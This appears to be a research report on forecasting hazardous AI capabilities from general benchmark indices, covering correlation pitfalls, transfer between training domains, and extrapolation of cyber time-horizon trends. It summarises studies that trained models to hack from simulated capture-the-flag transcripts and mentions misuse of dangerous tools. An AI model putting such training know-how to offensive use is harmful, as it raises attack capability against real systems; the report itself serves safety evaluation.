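| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same ten-point gain in ECI adds 20 percentage points to the score on one test and 47 on the other. A forecaster therefore can't predict from an increase in a model's ECI how much its score on a hazard test will rise without estimating that test's difficulty and slope.

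*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method using 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The single number explained an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

### What the single number misses

The residuals, the parts of the scores that the index does not predict, are partly noise, but Epoch AI found a pattern in them. Its second principal component, which was only borderline significant, gave positive weight to tests of long computer tasks and negative weight to video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI named this component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

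A forecaster should therefore expect prediction errors for one developer's models to be in the same direction. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found this with separate indices for the two fields. Most generations of Claude scored higher on the software index than on the general ECI, and many scored lower on the mathematics index. The mathematics gap may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general ECI.

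Epoch AI builds these domain indices by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimating each model's capability from its scores in one field. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with an ECI of 160. SecureBio uses the ECI's method for a biology index that draws on more than a dozen measures. Epoch AI also has a cyber index, for which it had to add 34 benchmarks because the general pool contained almost no cyber benchmarks.

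The method in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* scales every domain index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The domain indices therefore cannot show whether all models are steadily improving faster at one hazardous skill than at everything else, which seriously limits their use for forecasting hazards. They can still reveal a sudden jump, or one family of models pulling ahead of the others.

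A September 2026 extension of the ECI replaces the single score with scores on four axes: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic tasks (long tasks that a model does by itself) and older question-answering tests. Leading models beat every human group on the scientific axis but trail human experts on abstract puzzles, a difference that a single index could not show. The multiple-choice tests of hazardous biology and chemistry fell on the scientific axis, alongside ordinary science exams.

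The four-axis version predicts missing scores better than a single index does, but it has data for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-takers and benchmarks. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to assume that new models usually improve on older ones from the same family and that human experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently. For now, the four axes are better for generating ideas about which skills go together than for estimating a particular model's hazardous abilities.

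### How old models inflate the correlation

Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. A high correlation between two tests may therefore show only that both scores rise over time, and say little about differences between current models. Take twelve invented models:

| Year | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Correlation within the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: general score, hazard score | 15, 10 | 15, 20 | 25, 10 | 25, 20 | 0 |
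| 2024: general score, hazard score | 45, 40 | 45, 50 | 55, 40 | 55, 50 | 0 |
| 2026: general score, hazard score | 75, 70 | 75, 80 | 85, 70 | 85, 80 | 0 |

Within each year, the general score does not help predict the hazard score, even though the ordinary (Pearson) correlation across all twelve models is 0.96. A line fitted to all twelve predicts hazard scores of 69 and 79 for 2026 models with general scores of 75 and 85, but the actual average hazard score is 75 in both cases. An evaluator who used the line to choose which current models to test would do no better than chance.

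Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for this effect in real scores. For 19 models on five tests, the first component explained 90% of the variance. After he removed each test's trend over time, it explained 77%. He then divided models by release date, using four tests:

| Release dates | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
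| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

When Krakauer instead added models one at a time and kept all the old ones, the share was still 93% at the end, because the older models hid the disagreement among the newest.

The 64% figure comes from only four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance whatever the scores were. Krakauer says the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. After removing the first component, he finds mostly negative correlations between tests, with an average of −0.24. This is not evidence of specialisation, because the average would be −0.25 for any five tests with equal weights and equal residual spread. The stronger evidence of specialisation is that two pairs of tests, one of difficult reasoning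 and one of routine execution, stayed positively correlated.

Two larger studies found a similar drop. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, on twelve benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed 4,395 open models on 19 tasks, and adjusted for parameter count instead of release date.

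| Study | Measure of agreement | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer: 19 models, 5 tests | Variance explained by the first component | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu: 96 configurations, 12 tests | First factor's share of the variance that tests have in common | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns: 4,395 models, 19 tasks | Average rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Zhu's 14.9-point drop has a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7, so it could be due to chance. But in all three studies, time or size explains some of the correlation, and a substantial part remains.

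Low correlations among current models can also be misleading. Suppose that a hazard score always equals the general score plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. If general scores across many years have a standard deviation of 25, the correlation is 0.98. Among current models, whose general scores have a standard deviation of only 3, it is 0.51. The correlation is lower only because current models' general scores vary less, while the relationship between the two scores and the typical prediction error are the same in both groups.

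The fall to 64% among Krakauer's newest models may have a similar cause, since several scored near the maximum on the older tests. A forecaster choosing between models or setting an alert level needs the typical size of the residuals in percentage points more than the correlation.

### Studies of hazardous tests

In an early test, Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) compared the general capability of 26 chat models with their scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone cause harm. They measured general capability as the first component of the models' scores on twelve ordinary benchmarks.

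| WMDP subject | Rank correlation with general score | Rank correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

These correlations are high. In the same study, pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675, though a combined score would normally correlate more strongly than a single test. With 26 models, the 95% interval for the biology correlation is roughly 0.74 to 0.94.

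Two features of the study probably raised the correlation. The models ranged from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion, and a wide range of sizes inflates correlations just as a wide range of dates does. The general score also included MMLU and a medical exam, which, like WMDP, are multiple-choice tests of knowledge. The result is good evidence that general scores predict what a model knows about hazardous subjects, but weaker evidence about what current models can do.

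Some results go beyond question answering. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from simple benchmarks, using a relationship fitted only to weaker models. Ho and colleagues found that their index explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark. This is encouraging for hazards that depend on long computer tasks, but the models in Ho's comparison spanned several years, so part of the agreement comes from both measures rising over time.

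*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested 32 models and found a rank correlation of 0.82 between measures of functional biological risk and ability in biology. The correlation between the risk measure and how often models refused requests was −0.05. The risk and ability measures come from the same test, which may account for some of their agreement. The ability measure is also specific to biology, so the study supports using a biology index to predict biological hazards more than it supports using a general one.

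A general capability index can help a forecaster estimate when a model will be able to do something, but not whether it will be willing to or whether its safeguards will hold. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general capability and how safely they behaved when given the chance to misuse dangerous tools. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) suggested that hazardous knowledge and the tendency to refuse harmful requests may be independent.

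Even a perfect prediction of a model's score on a hazard test would not show whether the model would cause actual harm. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* treats low scores on biology benchmarks as good evidence that a model adds little risk, but high scores as ambiguous. The gap between o3's virology score and the results of the 2025 laboratory trial is an example of this ambiguity.

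Errors build up with each step from a general index to a biology test to laboratory success. Suppose the index has a correlation of 0.875 with the test, and the test has a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure) with what novices achieve in a laboratory. If the index is related to laboratory success only through the test, their correlation is 0.875 × 0.5, or about 0.44. Knowing the index would then reduce the typical error in forecasting laboratory success by only about 10%.

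Nobody appears to have published a correlation between a general index and uplift trials across a useful number of models, and few uplift trials exist. Long simulated cyberattacks are also too new to have produced much data. Results can differ between tests even within one hazardous field. AISI found that an open-weight model did relatively better on narrow cyber tasks than on long attacks.

### Turning residuals into a forecast interval

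A forecaster can use the errors of past predictions to estimate how far off a new one may be. This requires a set of models with both a general index and a score on the hazard test. The forecaster fits a curve to the older models, uses it to predict the newer models' hazard scores, and records the errors. Errors on the older models usually understate the error to expect on new ones, because the curve was fitted to them.

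Zhu predicted models' scores on four benchmarks of professional and agentic work from their scores on the other benchmarks in the set. The table gives his typical errors as a fraction of the standard deviation of scores across models. The last column assumes that this standard deviation is 20 percentage points (an invented figure) and that errors follow a bell curve.

| Information used | Typical error (standard deviations) | 90% interval (percentage points) |
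|---|---|---|
| None, so the forecast is the average score | 1.00 | ±33 |
| Release date and scale | 0.741 | ±24 |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 0.474 | ±16 |
| Three factors from the other benchmarks | 0.433 | ±14 |

The general average halves the width of the interval and predicts clearly better than the release date, so it does more than track time. Using three factors instead of one number improves the prediction slightly further, but that improvement disappeared when Zhu used a different family of statistical methods.

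An interval of 16 points either way is probably too narrow for a hazardous skill. Zhu tested on a random fifth of the configurations at a time, so his predictions could draw on models as new as the ones he was predicting. When predicting each professional benchmark, he also kept the others in the data. A hazardous skill with no similar benchmark, in a model more capable than any before it, would be harder to predict.

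The ECI provides a way to calculate an interval for one test. Epoch AI's formula for the spread of actual scores around the expected score μ is

standard deviation = 2s × √[μ(1 − μ)]

where s is the spread on that benchmark for a model expected to score 50%. The spread shrinks near 0% and 100%, where scores have less room to vary.

As an invented example, suppose a hazard test has a difficulty of 155, a slope of 0.1 and s = 10 points, and a new model has an ECI of 160. The model's expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) = 62%. The standard deviation is 2 × 0.10 × √(0.62 × 0.38) = 9.7 points, which gives a 90% interval of about 46% to 78%. If the alert level is 70%, the model has about a 21% chance of reaching it. If s were 5 points, the interval would be 54% to 70% and the chance would be about 5%.

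This calculation treats the difficulty, the slope and the model's ECI as known, but a forecaster with few models has only rough estimates of them. For a straight-line fit, the usual allowance is

prediction ± t × s × √[1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

where s is now the standard deviation of the residuals, n is the number of models, x is the new model's index, and x̄ is the average index of the models already tested. The multiplier t is 1.645 for a very large sample and 1.86 for ten models. The last term grows as the new model moves away from the others, which frontier models usually do. If that term is 0.3 and there are ten models, the same residual spread of 9.7 points gives an interval of about ±21 points instead of ±16. The example's range widens to 41% to 84%.

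The forecaster should also check whether one developer's models tend to score above their predictions or below them. If earlier models from the same company beat their predictions by an average of 8 points, the best estimate for the new model could be as high as 70%, and its chance of reaching the alert level would rise from 21% to about 50%. With only two or three earlier models, a smaller adjustment is wiser, because part of the average may be luck.

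### When the index is good enough

An evaluator can rely on the index to postpone a direct test if the upper end of the interval falls below the alert level. In the invented example with s = 10 points, a model's expected score reaches 70% at an ECI of about 163. But an evaluator who accepts only a 5% chance of missing a model above the alert level has to start direct testing at about 156. The difference is about a third of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If s were 5 points, testing could wait until about 160. Better predictions therefore reduce the number of direct tests needed, and an evaluator can work out whether this justifies collecting more data.

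If the interval includes the alert level, the evaluator should run the direct test. This will often happen with the newest models, where a mistake would matter most. The index is more useful for ruling out the many smaller and older models that are far below the alert level.

General scores are least reliable for predicting success at the limiting step of a hazard. By definition, models rarely succeed at that step, so most of the available scores are close to zero. Ho and colleagues warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. A forecaster who relied on those estimates would expect success later than it is likely to come. Scores that measure partial progress also help with this problem.

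Errors also compound when forecasters use one index instead of testing each step of a hazardous task. If the index predicts a 60% success rate on each of five steps, the predicted overall success rate is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If the model is better at the whole field than its index suggests and succeeds at each step 70% of the time, the overall rate is about 17%. An error of ten percentage points per step, which is unremarkable on a single test, therefore makes the actual overall rate about twice the forecast.

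Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that highly specialised models may have a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field. A model trained mainly on biological data could therefore pass a screen based on general scores and still be dangerous. Evaluators should directly test any model trained heavily on a hazardous subject, whatever its ECI.

Each direct test also checks the index. About one model in twenty should score above the upper end of a 90% interval. Two unrelated models in a row would do so by chance only about once in 400 pairs, so if that happens, the old relationship has probably changed. The evaluator should then go back to testing every new frontier model directly until there are enough results to fit a new curve.

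## Whether training gains carry over to other tasks

A general capability index can predict hazard scores well for years and then fail when the cause of the correlation changes. For example, general and hazardous skills may have risen together because developers trained models on both, in which case the correlation could break as soon as developers stopped training one of them. But if training on ordinary tasks also improves hazardous skills, a dangerous capability could appear without anyone working on it. Experiments have found transfer mainly between tasks that call for similar ways of working, and much less between dissimilar tasks. This gives more reason to expect general progress to improve many cyber skills than to expect it to help with hands-on laboratory work.

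### Two explanations for the same scores

Epoch AI describes two worlds in which one number would capture much of the variation in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve only that ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to do unrelated work to improve each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers fund work on all of these abilities.

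Training gains have carried over to other tasks in some AI systems but not in others. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Large language models learned to predict the next token of ordinary web text and came to outperform specialised programs at many language tasks.

An invented example shows why the difference matters for a hazard:

| Test | 2025 | 2026, deep world | 2026, contingent world |
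|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Science questions | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Hazard test that nobody trains for | 20% | 40% | 20% |

The first three rows are the same in both worlds, so a forecaster can't use those scores to work out what to expect in the last row. A forecaster who thinks the two worlds are equally likely might forecast 30%, which is not the expected score in either world. With a typical error of 6 points in either world, the model has about a 40% chance of reaching an alert level of 35%. A bell curve centred on 30% with the same error would put that chance at only 20%.

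If training gains mostly don't carry over to other tasks, forecasting a dangerous capability largely means forecasting which training companies will pay for. Few dangerous capabilities get no training at all, though, because a company that wants to sell its model to security teams or drug developers will train some of the skills that an attacker also needs.

### How training makes models uneven

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge and varied body of text, which improves many skills at once but favours those that people write about. Post-training then prepares the model for particular uses. In this stage, the model may imitate worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) or use reinforcement learning to improve from attempts that a computer can mark.

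Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, used a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each problem, a program marks them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. If all eight fail, or all eight succeed, none is better than the rest and the model learns nothing from that problem. With independent attempts, the chance of a useful mixture depends on how good the model already is:

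| Current success rate | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure | 8% | 34% | 57% | 99% |

This kind of training therefore improves half-learned skills much faster than missing ones, which widens the gaps between them. Models almost always fail at the limiting step of a hazard, so the training does little to improve that step directly. Once other training has raised their success rate on it to 5% or 10%, they can improve quickly.

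In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a model on long office tasks, but it rarely finished them. So they first had it imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, then gave it partial credit for each requirement it met.

Morris and colleagues suggest that more or different pretraining data may make a model's abilities more even across tasks, while fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may make them less even. They propose this for investigation and did not test it.

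Many cyber tasks are easy to check. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to retrieve a hidden string, and a program checks whether its answer is correct. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes a benchmark of real software flaws that counts a crash as a success only if the repaired version of the program does not also crash.

Developers may not need a working system to attack when training models to hack. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from 6,188 public accounts of how people had solved hacking challenges. One model played the competitor, another imitated the computer's responses, and the researchers kept only transcripts that ended with the string that solved the challenge.

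Other cyber skills are harder to grade. A report of a new flaw may be a false alarm, so someone has to confirm it, and no program can easily determine whether a message would deceive a particular employee.

Laboratory attempts are slow and need a person to carry them out, so running the thousands that reinforcement learning requires would be expensive. Written questions about laboratory work are much easier to mark. Training could therefore raise a model's scores on tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test without making it much better at giving the advice that a struggling novice needs.

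### Training in one domain and testing in others

The direct way to measure transfer is to train a model in one domain and test it in several, before and after training. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, and Yang's group did this with models that had only been pretrained. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, used a smaller model that had already learned step-by-step reasoning. Ritchie's group at Surge AI, which sells training data, used a far larger model.

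| Study | Starting model | Training domain | Gain at home (points) | Gain elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | Mathematics | 26.2 | 20.8 on coding, science, planning and medical questions |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 on science, 9.0 on logic, 3.8 on puzzles |
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Mathematics | 3.1 | −1.8 on coding and knowledge questions |
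| Ritchie and colleagues | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Office work | 17.5 | 5.8 on software engineering |

Most of the 20.8-point gain in the first row comes from one planning test, on which the model rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Versions trained by imitation reached similar scores on that test, so the original model may simply have been bad at giving answers in the required form. The average gain on the other tests is 9.5 points, which is still substantial and includes a rise from 29.7% to 40.6% in coding.

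The training method mattered as much as the subject. When Huan and colleagues trained the same model to imitate a stronger model's solutions to the mathematics problems, its coding score fell to 21.9% and its instruction-following score fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. After reinforcement learning instead, its instruction-following score was 70.0%. They saw a similar pattern in more than 20 models trained by other groups.

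Yang and colleagues trained four copies of their model, each on 5,000 problems from a different domain. The table gives the gain on each test in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | **25.7** | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | **27.3** | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | **76.6** | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | **26.7** |

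Training on logic improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's pretraining data included a lot of mathematics, and that almost any practice in reasoning helped it use what it had learned. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on puzzles improved on hard mathematics tests.

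Scores on the logic and puzzle tests changed much less unless the model trained on the same kind of problem. Training on logic raised the logic score from 21% to 98%, though that test used the same type of puzzle as the training. A narrow skill can jump like this after a few thousand examples, with little change in other skills to warn forecasters.

The gains in science are harder to interpret. The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing should score 25%, but the models started at around 10%. After mathematics training the score was 19.6%, still below guessing. Some or all of that apparent transfer may come from the model learning to finish its answers properly.

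### Why the studies disagree

The starting model probably explains much of the difference between Hu and colleagues' results and those of the studies that found broad gains. A model fresh from pretraining has a lot of unused ability for reinforcement learning to bring out, and it also has to learn how to present an answer. Hu's main model had already been trained past this stage, so it had less to gain in any domain. When the researchers repeated the mathematics training with a different starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 in other domains. The gap between gains in the training domain and gains elsewhere also widened as training went on, before levelling off, so early gains may be broader than later ones.

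The studies also differ in which other tasks they tested. Hu and colleagues found that mathematics training improved coding but hurt performance on knowledge questions, including those on law, finance and medicine. Their average of −1.8 combines these opposite effects. Huan's group agrees with them about transfer from mathematics to coding. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fits this explanation less well. In that study, mathematics training carried over to other mathematics tests but not readily to code, science or logic, and the largest models, with 14 billion parameters, got worse at one kind of logic puzzle.

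Training can also undo earlier gains. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on science and then on mathematics scored 12.9 points lower on science than one trained on science alone. Training on science, mathematics and logic together avoided the loss. A new version of a model could therefore be worse than the old one at a hazardous task even if its general score is higher.

Frontier models have had extensive post-training, which makes them more like Hu's starting model than Yang's. But they are much larger than either model, and their developers train them on many domains at once. The study by Ritchie and colleagues is closer to current practice. They trained a model on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, web research and scheduling, but no software engineering. After training, the model solved about 42 more of 731 software problems than before.

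The trained model also ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and added an average of 112 lines of code instead of 416. Checking results and keeping to the original goal are useful in almost any long task, including a cyberattack. These results come from a single training run by a company with a commercial interest in them, with no comparison to the same amount of software training. The trained model solved 77 problems that the original had failed, but if all the figures come from the same runs, it also failed about 35 that the original had solved.

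### From general coding to security

Training on one part of coding can help a lot with some other parts and much less with others. In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on synthetic exercises such as finding the function that needs changing. The agents gained 25.4 points at fixing real software issues, 7.9 at writing tests and 5.1 at building software libraries.

Security seems to be further from software engineering. Zhuo and colleagues tested general models and specialised software-engineering agents on 323 hacking challenges, then trained both on simulated transcripts.

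| Model | Average score before security training | After |
|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion parameters | 10.8% | 16.8% |
| Software engineering, 7 billion | 0% | 16.7% |
| General, 32 billion | 23.2% | 27.9% |
| Software engineering, 32 billion | 12.7% | 26.3% |

Before security training, the models specialized for software did worse than the general models. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) also states that code-centric training does not transfer well to security, but it cites Zhuo's group, so it is not separate confirmation.

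The specialists scored zero at first, but after some practice they almost matched the other agents. That looks more like trouble with the testing software than a lack of relevant knowledge. Training on software tasks may have made the specialists too rigid to handle an unfamiliar setting, much as imitation damaged other skills in Huan's experiment. However, the comparison is imperfect because the specialists started from a different version of the underlying model, one built for coding.

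The best evidence that training gains do carry over comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for its cyber capabilities, which followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The model also scored 16.6 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on a test of ordinary command-line work. If Anthropic's account is right, those general improvements largely explain how Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack.

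Anthropic knows what it trained on, so its account deserves weight. But it did not publish a comparison with a model that lacked the extra coding training, and "not explicitly" does not rule out security problems among the ordinary coding tasks. The gains also seem uneven within cyber. Epoch AI found clear evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at exploiting known flaws, but could not tell how much better it was at finding new ones. This apparent unevenness is only weak evidence against a deep world, since earlier models were already good at finding flaws and no suitable benchmark could still show an improvement.

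### Weighing the two worlds

The strongest evidence for broad transfer comes from Mythos Preview and the office-work experiment, which both involve large models doing long tasks with tools. Results from small models trained on narrow sets of puzzles may understate how much transfer frontier developers get.

Developers' spending supports the case that training gains carry over only to a limited extent. Developers know more than anyone else about how well training transfers, yet they spend heavily on specialised tasks. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on reinforcement learning environments, the simulated workplaces in which models practise. According to 许, in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, the research firm SemiAnalysis expects the leading labs' data budgets to pass $10 billion in 2026 and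 puts the price of one high-quality software task at five figures.

Epoch AI also treats Claude's strength in coding and weakness in mathematics as mild evidence for the contingent world. The mathematics gap has narrowed more recently, but this fits either world, since coding gains may have carried over to mathematics or Anthropic may have spent more on mathematics training.

General working habits probably carry over to many tasks, while specialised knowledge probably mostly does not. If so, a hazard that depends on planning, using tools and recovering from errors on a computer should rise with general progress. There is much less reason to expect this of a hazard that depends on knowing why a cell culture died, and nobody appears to have tested whether training on ordinary tasks improves a model's help with physical laboratory work.

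### Signs to watch for

Total spending on training environments is by itself a poor guide to whether gains carry over to other tasks. A developer might spend just as much if each environment made the model better at everything. A better guide is whether scores in a field rise only after developers start buying tasks for it.

Epoch AI proposes finding an unusual test that models have not trained on and checking whether scores on it follow the general index. But outsiders rarely know what a model has trained on, and the tests that get the most attention are those on which leading models do badly. This selection would make transfer look weaker than it is. An evaluator can reduce both problems by writing new tasks, keeping them private and committing, before seeing any scores, to publish the results.

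| Sign | Points towards | Adjustment to a hazard forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on private, unusual tests rise in step with the general index | Deep | Use the index, even if no developer trains for the hazard |
| Those scores stay flat while the index rises | Contingent | Forecast what developers will train on, and give less weight to the index |
| Scores in a field rise only after developers buy training tasks for it | Contingent | Treat new spending in a hazardous field as a reason to test early |
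| A hazard score jumps although the developer did no related training | Deep | Expect other developers' models to follow as their general scores rise |

Transfer is probably partial, so a forecaster can estimate its degree directly. Suppose the index predicts that a new model will rise from 20% to 40% on a private hazard test, but it scores 28%. It gained 8 of the 20 predicted points, so the transfer share is 0.4. If the typical error is 6 points, the error on that share is 0.3, so one model's result isn't enough to confidently rule out either full transfer or no transfer. Averaging four similar results with independent errors would cut the error to 0.15. If the index again predicts a 20-point rise for the next model, the forecaster would predict an 8-point rise.

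It is not necessarily reassuring if only a small share of a training gain carries over to other tasks. Zhuo and colleagues doubled a software agent's hacking score by training it on 9,464 simulated transcripts, and anyone can attempt something similar with an open-weight model. If skills depend mainly on what a model was trained on, a model may need only one more training run to gain a skill it lacks. Evaluators should therefore test open-weight models both before and after some specialised training.

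## Extrapolating the trend, with cyber capability as the example

A dangerous skill may improve steadily enough to forecast from its past scores, even when training gains only partly carry over between tasks. Among dangerous capabilities, cyber has the best data for this, because the tests run entirely on computers and several groups have repeated them on successive models. All of these groups found rapid exponential or steady growth, and the newest models then exceeded the trend. Extrapolation gives a useful first estimate for cyber, but so far capabilities have arrived earlier than it predicted.

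### From test results to a date

The forecaster first turns each model's results into a time horizon by fitting a logistic curve:

p = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^β]

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a human expert, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve means finding the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

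Suppose a model completes 75% of one-hour tasks and 25% of nine-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall ninefold, from 3:1 to 1:3, as the tasks become nine times longer, so β is 1. The time horizon h is three hours, where the odds are even. On a multiple-choice test, the formula becomes p = c + (1 − c) / [1 + (t / h)^β], where c is the chance of guessing correctly.

The next step is to fit an exponential across frontier models, meaning those with a longer time horizon than any model before them:

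H(T) = H₀ × 2^((T − T₀) / d)

H(T) is the frontier time horizon at date T, H₀ is its value at a starting date T₀, and d is the doubling time. To estimate d, the forecaster plots the base-2 logarithm of each model's time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope is the number of doublings per month, and d is 1 divided by the slope.

Finally, the forecaster converts a target into a date:

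number of doublings = log₂(target / current time horizon)

months to target = number of doublings × d

A time horizon must double five times to grow from 30 minutes to 16 hours. If it doubles every six months, that takes 30 months.

The current value and the target must use the same success rate. With a β of 1, a forecaster who mixed a 50% time horizon with an 80% one would be wrong by two doubling times. The forecast date is a release date, and the developer will usually have had the model for some time before then.

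### How much trends differ between domains

A doubling time from one domain can be badly wrong for another. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons from published results on existing tests. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, time horizons ranged from 50 minutes to 200 or more and doubled every two to six months. On tests of operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, they were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, with its time horizon doubling about every 20 months.

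Models can be much weaker in one field than in another yet only a short time behind. A fiftyfold difference is 5.6 doublings, which takes about 23 months at four months per doubling. This agrees with METR's remark that computer use was about two years behind. At Tesla's rate, closing the same gap would take more than nine years. A forecaster therefore needs to know how fast models are improving in a hazardous field as well as how weak they currently are.

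METR described the individual results as noisy. One of its researchers estimated how long humans take on mathematics problems by timing himself, and on programming puzzles from his own interview practice. The driving data came from a website that collects reports from Tesla drivers, and METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla. None of the tests measured a dangerous capability. The levels are also long out of date, so the comparison is most useful as an example of how widely growth rates can differ.

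Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, describes a more recent study of ordinary office work, in which MIT researchers collected 17,000 evaluations from workers on about 3,000 text-based tasks. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the length of tasks that frontier models completed with 50% success rose from 3–4 hours to a week, and the length at 70% success rose from one minute to one hour.

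If a week means 40 working hours, the 50% time horizon doubled about every 4.3 months and the 70% time horizon about every 2.5 months. The rates differ because success on these tasks depends very little on their length, so a small improvement in the success rate lengthens the time horizon a lot. A single doubling time would describe this progress poorly.

### AISI's cyber trend

AISI tracks frontier models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks. In these tasks, models must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems, and the longest task would take an expert 12 hours. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which raised the implied growth from about 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold a year.

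AISI checked whether the new estimate depended on any one model by leaving each out in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

### A backtest

A backtest applies a forecasting method to the past to see how well it would have worked. AISI put the 80% time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Eight hours is 30 times longer, or 4.9 doublings. If the time horizon doubled every eight months, models would reach eight hours after 39 months, around the end of 2028. If it doubled every 4.7 months, they would get there after 23 months, in the late summer of 2027.

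Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, between six and seven months after Sonnet 4.5, and solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Extrapolating the two trends had given a time horizon of roughly 28 or 42 minutes by then.

Some of this error may come from the measurements. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes Sonnet 4.5 as below the cyber frontier, so the backtest starts from too low a point. AISI also had only a few human timings for the six longest tasks, and experts might complete them faster than AISI assumed. The table shows the effect of two invented corrections.

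| Correction | Doublings needed | Forecast at 8 months per doubling | Forecast at 4.7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 39 months | 23 months |
| Frontier time horizon was really 32 minutes | 3.9 | 31 months | 18 months |
| Long tasks take experts a third of the stated time | 3.3 | 27 months | 16 months |
| Both | 2.3 | 19 months | 11 months |
| **Actual** | | **6 to 7 months** | **6 to 7 months** |

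Even with both corrections, the faster trend is more than four months late.

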